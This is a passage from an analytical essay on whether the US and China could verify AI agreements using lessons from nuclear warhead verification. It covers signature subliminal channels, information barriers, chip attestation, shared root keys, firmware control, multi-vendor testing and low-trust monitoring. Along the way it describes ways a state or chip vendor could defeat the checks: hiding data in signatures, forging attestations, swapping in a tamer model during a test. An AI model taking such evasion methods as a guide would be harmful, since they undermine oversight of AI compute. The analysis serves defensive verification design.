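For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3. The station signs the message 10 and hides the number 7. Then x = 5^7, which wraps around at 23 to 17, and y = 13, because 3 × 17 + 7 × 13 = 142, which wraps around at 22 to 10. The receiver knows u, so it can calculate (10 − 3 × 17) ÷ 13, which is 7 in arithmetic that wraps around at 22. The host state doesn't know u, so with numbers of realistic size it can't tell the hidden message from a random number.

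Simmons's paper gave a second method, but J. M. Pollard broke the signature scheme behind it within a week of the presentation. The general problem remained, and Simmons (1998) reports in *The history of subliminal channels* that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature.

Simmons traced the discovery to a 1978 plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were occupied. Identifying one silo takes only 10 bits, so even a small hidden channel could have given away a missile's position. Some of this background may be wrong, though the mathematics doesn't depend on it. The blog post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's objection that the arms treaty of the time didn't require cuts to Minuteman missiles, and that Simmons may have meant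 a different missile.

Attestation signatures have the same weakness. In China's SM2 method, someone who knows a chip's secret number d can calculate the supposedly random number k from any signature:

k = s(1 + d) + rd

With the small numbers used earlier to illustrate SM2, this gives 65 × 5 + 50 × 4 = 525, which wraps around to 20, the value of k. ECDSA, the related method that AMD uses, also reveals its random number to anyone with the key. A vendor that can compute its chips' keys could therefore write firmware that hides data in ordinary attestations, and the host state would see only valid signatures.

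An SM2 signature can hide about 32 bytes, which is enough for an encryption key. If a spy had recorded the host state sending the weights to the enclave, one signature could give the spy the key to decrypt the recording. Nobody could steal the weights directly through signatures, because a trillion-byte model would need about 31 billion of them.

### Information barriers in practice

*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes the usual layout. The detectors and the computer that evaluates their readings sit inside a shielded enclosure, and the display, controls and power supply are outside. Everything that crosses the boundary has to go through a filter that passes only unclassified information.

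Designers can define a pass in two ways. In the attribute approach, the device checks whether the object has agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chose to measure attributes in the Trilateral Initiative, their joint project from 1996 to 2002. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, the project's detector would check whether plutonium was present, how much there was and which isotopes it contained. American researchers built a related system that measured six attributes. Four of its computers collected data from the detectors, and a fifth combined the results.

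*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how the Americans demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation. The Russians chose a sample of plutonium oxide for a repeat measurement. The Americans then showed that the system shut itself down if somebody tried to breach the barrier. They invited the Russians to come closer and question the experts only after switching the system off. The demonstration is useful evidence that the barrier could protect the host state's secrets, but weaker evidence that the result was correct, because the Americans had built the system and were running it.

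Britain and Norway began their own project in 2007. Hoibraten (2011), in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*, calls it the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them worked together on warhead dismantlement. The British couldn't share weapon secrets with Norway, so the first device detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for the weapon material. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that the substitute let the two teams discuss every technical problem freely. A second device measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The teams published the circuit diagrams and the software.

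Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) uses templates. Its tamper-proof enclosure holds two computers, one for the secret side of the barrier and one for the open side. Template systems can use simpler detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours, but the template is secret, and somebody has to store it between inspections.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that projects to build radiation measurement devices for verifying dismantlement tried to keep the devices simple and mostly failed. One American system ran Windows XP, and several systems relied on commercial parts with closed firmware. Kütt and Glaser conclude that after thirty years, no one had demonstrated a device that a host state would allow near a classified object and whose measurements an inspecting state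 would trust.

### Designing it together, then choosing at random

If one side designs the equipment, the other has to check an unfamiliar design for tricks. Joint design reduces this work because both sides know why each part is there. The Trilateral Initiative tried joint design with its plutonium detector, the AVNG. Smith's *AVNG* lists the United States, Russia and the IAEA as joint developers. *Progress of the AVNG System*, by Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, lists twelve scientists from Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov as authors alongside Americans. Politics ended the initiative, but work on the detector continued, and scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

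Joint design still doesn't prove that a finished box matches the drawings. Random selection deals with that, and it also gets around the quarrel over who handles the box last:

1. The two states agree on a design and make, say, ten copies.
2. The host state checks every copy and certifies that none will leak.
3. The inspecting state picks one copy at random for the inspection, and at least one other to take home.
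4. The host state keeps the first copy after the measurement, because it may contain secrets.
5. The inspecting state takes the others apart, since they have never been near a warhead.

Suppose the host state has secretly rigged m of the ten copies, and the inspecting state takes one home. The trick works if the copy used is rigged and the copy taken home isn't. The chance of this is:

(m ÷ 10) × ((10 − m) ÷ 9)

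The cheat does best by rigging five copies, which works about 28% of the time but also gives the inspecting state a rigged copy half the time. If the inspecting state takes four copies home, the cheat's best chance of success falls to 11%, and the chance of handing over a rigged copy rises to 67%.

These numbers hold only if the laboratory can recognise any rigged copy it examines. If it can't, the host state can rig all ten and succeed every time. Random selection therefore replaces the need to trust one box with the need to understand its design, which helps only if the design is simple enough to understand.

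Britain and Norway tried random selection in a 2010 exercise. Britain played the host state and insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, to protect its security. According to the UK government (2012), Britain agreed in return to random selection and a confirmatory inspection.

### Seals between visits

After inspectors leave, the host state has months alone with whatever they leave behind. A seal should make it obvious if someone has opened a container, though it won't stop them from doing so. The 2010 exercise tested seals, and the US Department of Energy (2017) lists exchanges on the chain of custody as part of the joint work of American and British laboratories.

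Electronic monitors need more than a seal. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a family of Sandia devices that includes cameras, door switches and motion detectors. Each device signs its data at the source and numbers its messages, so the host state can't change or drop a message undetected. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device destroys its signing key.

The host state still wants to see what data leaves its building. *Novel Authentication* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device called the Red Box, which checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment, signs it and sends it to the host state first. The host state reviews the data and forwards it to the inspecting state, which can tell from the signature whether anything has changed. Simmons proposed the same bargain for the boreholes.

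### A detector built around a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser responded to the failures of modern electronics by running their detector on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors, so Kütt and Glaser think it may be the best understood microprocessor there is.

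They give two reasons for trusting such a chip. First, it can do so little that it has almost no room for a hidden program. Second, it was made in the 1970s, so a saboteur would have had to plant a flaw that would defeat a warhead detector nobody had yet designed, running software nobody had yet written. The flaw would also have had to go unnoticed for more than forty years.

The detector uses the template approach. A crystal turns each gamma ray into a pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. Two added circuit cards power the sensor and convert the pulses into numbers, and the computer sorts them into 256 energy levels. After 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, it merges the levels into 12 broad bins. It then compares each measured bin M with the template's bin T and adds up:

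(M − T)² ÷ T

If the template has 10,000 counts in one bin and the object gives 10,100, that bin adds 1 to the total, which is about what chance would produce. If the object gives 11,000, the bin adds 100. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a pass at a total of 100, but two states would negotiate their own limit.

They took 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source that stood in for the genuine warhead, and another 150 with a weak caesium source added to represent a fake. The totals for the two sets were clearly separate. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for one person to read every instruction.

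This shows that an old computer is good enough for the job, but not yet that two rival states would accept one. The team tested it on small laboratory sources, not warheads, and the circuit cards include later parts that don't have the 6502's history. A manufacturer still makes the 6502 today, so inspectors would also have to confirm that a chip was really old or that its circuit matched the known design. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy for this.

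### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

A zero-knowledge comparison is meant to reduce the trust needed in electronics by never recording secret information about the warhead. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 400 counts to one detector. The host state secretly preloads that detector with 600 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000, and it preloads the other detectors to reach the same total. If the inspectors see 1,000 in every detector, they learn only that the object matched. To stop the host state from tailoring the hidden counts to a fake, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the object and which to use on a warhead known to be real.

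Princeton University and a neighbouring government laboratory have built a system that uses this principle to compare objects. R&D World describes a Sandia alternative, CONFIDANTE, which doesn't need an instrument loaded with secret data, so inspectors can watch the measurement as it happens.

### What treaties actually used

| Method | Where governments or laboratories tried it | Has a treaty in force relied on it? |
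|---|---|---|
| Counting, watching and measuring from outside | Missile and bomber treaties | Yes |
| Seals, cameras and measurements of declared material | IAEA inspections | Yes |
| Signed data from unattended stations | Test-ban monitoring network | Not yet; the test-ban treaty was still awaiting entry into force in 2024 |
| Information barriers for warheads | Trilateral Initiative, UK-Norway project, TRIS | No |
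| Random choice among copies of a warhead detector | UK-Norway exercise | No |
| Old processors | Princeton laboratory | No |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Princeton and Sandia laboratories | No |

The treaties that worked mostly avoided the hard problem of verifying warheads. The START treaty limited bombers and missiles but did not require anyone to verify the destruction of a warhead. According to Mobility Engineering's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*, the United States cut the wings off B-52 bombers and left them in the Arizona desert for Russia to see. Russia did not need a trusted computer to check this. Under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, each side could make 20 inspections a year at first and 10 a year by the end, according to the newsletter Trust & Verify (2018). Inspectors could also keep a permanent watch on the exits of certain missile factories.

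IAEA inspectors rely on instruments inside other countries. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it on site and keep the facilities under surveillance, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). But this material is usually for power stations, so the host state has much less to hide and can let inspectors take a full reading.

Doubts about equipment can also help people who don't want a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union spent 1982 to 1990 renegotiating how to verify two limits on nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic measurements and then presented it as a fatal flaw. A government that wanted to keep developing AI without limits could do the same with doubts about whether chips can be trusted, and it would have a better technical case.

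### How far AI chips are from a warhead detector

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites nuclear verification as a precedent for checks on AI. Simmons's three signatures would be the easiest part to copy. Two rival states and a third party could each sign an evaluation's score, and no one of them could alter it afterwards. But the assumption of an honest sensor, which held for a borehole seismometer that the inspecting state could build itself, no longer holds when the sensor is the chip that runs the AI model. If the score is false, three valid signatures only prove that nobody changed it after it was signed.

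The chip is also much harder to examine. At one transistor per second, an engineer would need about 70 minutes to check the 6502 and more than 1,200 years to check a chip with 40 billion transistors, even ignoring the connections between them. Random selection works less well for the same reason. A host state could easily spare a few hundred of the thousands of chips in a data centre for a rival's laboratory to destroy, but the laboratory would have to know what a rigged chip looks like. If the vendor put the same flaw in every chip, the laboratory would have no clean one for comparison. If someone had copied a device key, the chips would show no trace of it.

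The two states also cannot use old hardware to run the model. A small language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion calculations for each word. Even at a million calculations a second, a generous estimate for the 6502, one word would take almost four and a half hours. Answering 500 questions with 200 words each would take about 50 years. A warhead detector can be slow because it only has to answer one yes-or-no question, and inspectors can wait a few minutes for the result.

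Kütt and Glaser's argument from age might help a little. A GPU made in 2022 predates any agreement on AI, so nobody could have designed a flaw in it to beat that agreement's particular test. But governments already had plenty of reasons to want a backdoor in AI chips by then, and a general one that reads an enclave's memory would work against any test. Unlike the 6502, a GPU can also be changed after it leaves the factory, because its maker can still sign new firmware for it.

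Trust also depends on who supplies the equipment. In the nuclear projects, the two states could design the box together, build separate parts, or choose ordinary components from a maker with no stake in the result. But if both sides' AI models run on Nvidia chips, one American company supplies the sensor, its firmware and the key that signs the reading.

Firmware causes the most practical difficulty. Two states could agree on a 4,000-byte program for a detector and use it unchanged for twenty years, because the detector never connects to a network and its software performs only one task. A chip vendor releases new firmware whenever it fixes a flaw. If that happened every month and a joint review took six months, the reviewers would finish January's version in July, when the data centre might be running code six versions newer. The states could freeze the firmware until the review was done,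 but researchers would keep publishing flaws in the frozen version, and the host state's engineers could read about them.

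## On what terms a rival state could accept vendor trust

Rival states can't design a modern AI chip together the way nuclear laboratories designed a detector. For the next few years, they would have to use chips from American or Chinese vendors. Researchers who have studied this mostly agree that a vendor's signature shouldn't be the only evidence that a rival is keeping an agreement. They disagree about whether to make the chip more trustworthy or build checks around it that would work even if the vendor lied.

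### Repairing the chip or checking around it

Gloria Z calls the vendors' power to create and certify chip keys the biggest open question about enclaves, and sees open hardware designs as the way forward. Letting an auditor into the factory wouldn't be enough, because everybody else would have to trust the auditor.

The flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") proposal would add a second processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors every instruction and all the data going to and from the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed flexHEG, recommend open-source designs for this processor, which both governments could read. But someone would still have to manufacture it, and one compromised processor would defeat the whole check.

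Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this kind of mechanism, and another 4 years to get it into enough data centres. If they started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, recommends giving up on processors that two rivals could both trust. One reason is that researchers have sabotaged chips during manufacture without adding circuits, a change that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In the draft's design, each state relies on its own hardware and on guards, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

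Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, on the chip and around it: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The chip's own features would give the clearest view of what it is doing, but the other five layers don't need the chip vendor's signature, so a government that forged an attestation would also have to fool the sensors and keep its own engineers quiet.

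Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They assume unfavourable technical and political conditions and still find that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment.

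Ansari argues that hardware for checking AI agreements doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This standard is sensible for attacks by the host state's engineers, who would have to open or alter the hardware. It works less well against the vendor, because copying a device key leaves no such evidence.

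### A vendor from a neutral country

There is no obvious candidate for a neutral vendor. South Korean companies such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions sell AI chips, but South Korea is an American ally. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and China claims Taiwan as its own territory. A new vendor in a more neutral country would probably still need American chip-design software, which Washington has already shown it can cut off by letter. Being based in a neutral country would not guarantee a vendor's independence either, since the CIA secretly controlled the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG for decades.

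A neutral vendor would be more useful for small parts. A laboratory in Brazil or India could plausibly build a device that only copies network traffic and computes hashes, and experts from both sides could understand all of it. The low-trust design also allows a third party's monitoring hardware to sit next to the inspecting state's. A cheating state would then have to defeat both sets of hardware at once and make both produce believable data.

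### Sharing the root key

Gloria Z suggests using more keys to spread trust over several parties. Two states could go further and split one root key between them, so that neither could certify a chip alone and nobody would have to hold the complete key.

Schnorr signatures, which use the same elliptic curves as SM2, make this fairly simple. The United States picks a secret number d₁ and China picks d₂. Each multiplies the agreed point G by its number and publishes the result. The joint public key is the sum:

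P = d₁G + d₂G

To certify a chip, the two states pick new random numbers, k₁ and k₂, and publish k₁G and k₂G, which add up to R. Both states calculate e, a hash of R and the chip's certificate. They then contribute:

s₁ = k₁ + ed₁ (United States)

s₂ = k₂ + ed₂ (China)

The signature is R and s, where s = s₁ + s₂. Anyone can check that:

sG = R + eP

For example, let G = 1, d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 4, so P = 7. If k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 20, then R = 30. If e = 2, the United States contributes 16 and China contributes 28. The total is 44, which equals 30 + 2 × 7. With numbers of realistic size, the United States couldn't compute China's contribution itself.

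The internet has a similar arrangement. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the key that secures the top of the address system at two sites. Each site has seven volunteers from different countries assigned to it, and at least three of them must take part whenever the key is used there. But both sites are in the United States, and a rival state would probably not accept that in a treaty.

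Nvidia would be very unlikely to give China half of the root key that all its customers depend on, and the US government wouldn't let it. The two states would need a separate treaty key, which they could use to certify the chips in declared data centres. Their officers would have to see each chip sign a fresh random number before they approved that chip's own key.

If both states had to sign each chip's certificate, neither could certify a fictitious chip alone, but someone could still use a copied key or misreport firmware. Each state would also have a veto, so China could hold up an American data centre by refusing to certify its new chips. The states could add a third keyholder and require only two of the three signatures, but then the United States and a friendly third state could certify a fictitious chip without China.

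### Taking firmware approval away from the vendor

If the verifier alone approved firmware, as Baker and colleagues suggest, China, as the verifier, could approve a version that leaked an American model or refuse to approve a repair. A fairer rule would require signatures from the vendor, the host state and the inspecting state. Baker and colleagues recommend something similar for any mechanism that can also enforce an agreement, because whoever approves updates could approve one that adds an off switch.

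Chips already in data centres check firmware only for the vendor's signature. The vendor could release firmware that also required both states' signatures, but it could later sign another version that didn't. The two states might together program a replacement for the separate security chip that checks firmware in some Nvidia equipment, and have it check all three signatures. They would still have to trust the code built permanently into the GPU.

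Britain's experience with Huawei suggests requiring from the start that both states be able to take source code they have read and rebuild from it the exact file that the chip will run.

Emergency fixes need their own rule, because a joint review might take months. The states could let a data centre install an emergency fix immediately and treat all results as provisional until the review was finished. The host state would keep encrypted records of the work done in the meantime, and inspectors could have some of that work repeated if the review found a problem.

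### Running the same test on both countries' chips

Suppose China is again inspecting an American model. This time the test runs on both an Nvidia server and a Huawei server, and the result counts only if the two servers agree. Assume for now that each vendor cheats with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and that a cheating vendor both falsifies the result and leaks the model.

Both vendors have to cheat to produce a false result:

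0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The model leaks if either vendor cheats:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

With a single vendor, both risks would be 0.1. Adding a second makes the inspecting state ten times less likely to get a false result but nearly doubles the host state's risk of a leak. With two vendors, the probability that exactly one cheats is 0.18, in which case the servers' outputs conflict and nobody gets a usable result. A third vendor would cut the chance of a false result to 0.001 and raise the chance of a leak to 0.271.

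But the vendors probably wouldn't act independently. If both were American and a single order from Washington could reach both, the chance of a false result would go back up to 0.1, and China would gain nothing from the second vendor.

With one vendor from each country, a more realistic assumption is that each obeys its own government. Washington can then make the Nvidia server report a false pass whenever it likes. China is still safe, because the Huawei server must also report a pass and Huawei has no reason to help Washington. To get a false pass from both servers, American spies would have to compromise the Huawei server without China noticing.

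The United States is much worse off. The Huawei server has to decrypt the model to run it. If Beijing has ordered Huawei to copy the weights, the chance that the server tries to leak them rises from 0.19 to 1, and only the walls and the controls on the cables can stop a leak. China's questions are exposed to Nvidia in the same way.

China could also have the Huawei server report a false failure. The Nvidia server's result would contradict it, so the United States would not be wrongly found in violation, but it would not have passed the check either. The two sides could resolve the disagreement by finding the first step at which the servers' calculations differ. If both servers have recorded hashes of every step, the two sides can compare the hashes halfway through, see which half contains the first difference, and repeat. A勝 trillion steps would take about 40 comparisons. That leaves one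 small piece of arithmetic in dispute, which either side can do on a computer it trusts.

This works only if honest servers get exactly the same numbers, but different chips round their arithmetic differently. A system called Verde gets identical results from language models on several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of the calculations and using 32-bit numbers. Matching results between Nvidia and Huawei chips would be harder. A model with a trillion parameters also takes up 4 terabytes at 32 bits, compared with 1 terabyte at 8 bits. If the states compared only the final scores and allowed a small difference, a dishonest vendor could cheat within that margin.

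### Splitting the model between them

The United States might prefer to split the model so that the Huawei server never holds all of it. A language model is a stack of layers, so the Nvidia server could run the first half and pass its results to the Huawei server for the second half. This needn't be slow. If the results for each word are 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, the Nvidia server sends about 32 kilobytes per word, or 3.2 gigabytes for 500 answers of 200 words.

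Stealing the whole model now requires both vendors to cheat. The drawback is that either one alone can now falsify the result by changing the numbers that pass through its server.

| Arrangement | False result, if each vendor cheats independently with probability 0.1 | Theft of the whole model, on the same assumption | If each vendor obeys its own government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia only | 0.1 | 0.1 | Washington can force a false pass |
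| The same test on both | 0.01 | 0.19 | China can rely on a pass, but the American model is exposed |
| Half the layers on each | 0.19 | 0.01 | Washington can force a false pass, and China can take half the model |

Splitting the layers is a bad deal for rival governments, because China loses the protection it wanted and half of a frontier model is still worth stealing.

The states could instead split every number in the model between two servers. For example, a weight of 7 could become 50 on one server and −43 on the other. If the input is 3, the servers calculate 150 and −129, which add up to 21, or 7 × 3. Each server sees only numbers that look random. The input has to be disguised as well, and the servers have to exchange a great many messages for the steps in a language model that aren't simple multiplication.

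PUMA, a system of this kind published in 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take almost a year. Researchers have since improved on this, but frontier models are much larger. PUMA also relied on every machine following the rules, and enforcing that would take more computation.

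### Keeping the secrets in one room

The low-trust design accepts that each state's computers will see secrets and tries to stop them from telling anyone. Its main purpose is to check what a data centre has been doing:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables compute hashes of the traffic. The inspecting state receives only the hashes.
2. The host state keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it. It calculates the hashes too, to confirm that the devices are sending nothing else.
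3. Later, the inspecting state chooses some of the hashes at random and asks about them through a link that carries data in one direction only.
4. The host state supplies the matching data to a secure set of computers inside its own facility, with no outside connection except the controlled links. Each state has its own computers there, and they check the data against the hashes and repeat the calculations.
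5. A result leaves only if both states' computers agree on it, and the host state sees everything that goes out.

Both states need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing strands of glass fibre, and inspectors can take those to a laboratory. No step depends on Nvidia's root key. The states could probably use the same room to test a model on secret questions, as long as they jointly destroyed the computers' memory afterwards.

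The inspecting state could do the heavy calculations on AI chips it didn't trust. Its own small computer would give the chips the inputs but not the answer the host state had claimed, so the chips couldn't just repeat it. But the host state supplies the inputs and could try to hide the answer in them.

Some information can still get out. A Chinese computer in the room could deliberately give a wrong result, which would block the release and so send one bit. If the states released 500 answers one at a time, the choice of which one to spoil would carry about 9 bits. At one spoiled answer per test, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 29 tests. The draft therefore proposes a limit on faults, with an investigation if it is exceeded.

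Nobody has built the complete system, and the draft describes its analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped. Monitoring a training run is harder than monitoring a model in use, because the devices have to cover the whole cluster or much faster connections. According to the draft, governments and companies are likely to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the host state would have to let a rival's equipment and inspectors into its best data centres for years. Some governments would dislike that more than trusting a vendor.

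### How much doubt an agreement can stand

A state can accept a doubtful signature if little depends on it. Let V be the benefit of an agreement to the inspecting state and D the damage from a violation it misses. Let v be the chance that the host state violates the agreement, f the chance that a forged attestation hides the violation, and e the chance that other evidence exposes it anyway. The agreement is worth having when:

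V > v × f × (1 − e) × D

The table assumes that v is 20%. The values of D are only illustrations.

| Agreement | Damage from a missed violation | Highest acceptable f with no other evidence | Highest acceptable f if other evidence exposes 80% of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary exchange of test results | 2 times the benefit | Any | Any |
| Required tests before a model's release | 50 times the benefit | 10% | 50% |
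| Binding limit on training | 500 times the benefit | 1% | 5% |

In a voluntary exchange, the inspecting state could tolerate even a vendor that always lied, because it would give up little in return for the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty at the other extreme, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and verify this partly by tracking chips. A state that obeyed such a limit while its rival secretly ignored it could fall badly behind.

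China might also assume that Washington could obtain a forgery whenever it wanted one, making f 100%. Other evidence alone would then have to expose 90% of violations of the testing rule and 99% of violations of the training limit, because the vendor's signature would add nothing.

Amodo recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. How much these other sources help depends on the violation. A secret training run lasts for weeks and involves a lot of people and electricity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though only in data centres whose operators weren't trying to fool them. Power use would be poor evidence if a state trained a secret model on 100 GPUs and used copied keys to report permitted work, because the permitted work would have used a similar amount of electricity.

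If the host state swaps in a tamer model for a test lasting a few minutes, it leaves much less evidence, because few people need to know and power use hardly changes. The inspecting state could later ask the public version of the model some of the same questions and compare the scores, but this would reveal the questions and wouldn't work for a model that only the host state's military uses.

Verifying a limit on training requires the most certainty, but the inspecting state also has the most outside evidence to draw on. Vendor trust may matter more for confidential evaluations, where the stakes are lower but the signed report may be nearly all the evidence the inspecting state has.

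### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

AI talks between the American and Chinese governments are still low-stakes. The dialogue came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of those talks.

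Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up the warning channel and hold another round of talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which cover an exchange of views on risks and benefits but don't mention checking anything. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described the plans for the next round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The plans it listed included definitions of serious risk, rules for reporting incidents and a role for more countries, but not verification.

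Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends such an exchange. Neither side needs an enclave for it, because a testing method can be useful even if the country that supplied it is lying about its own results.

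Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Apart from their agreement on military decisions, they showed little sign of moving towards binding limits. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarises their difference. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the US-China AI dialogue as due in November. It is unclear whether that round has taken place.

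Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. They discuss checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries might do research on verification that both could trust. They think any arrangement needs more research, testing and contact with officials and companies before it is ready to adopt.

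If the two governments discuss verification, they will find it hard to keep chips out of the AI talks. Nvidia would need Washington's agreement both to share control of firmware with China and to sell it the chips that American law now restricts. The warning channel would be an easier place to start. The governments could promise to use it whenever a signing key was stolen from one of their vendors, so that foreign inspectors wouldn't have to learn of the theft from the press.
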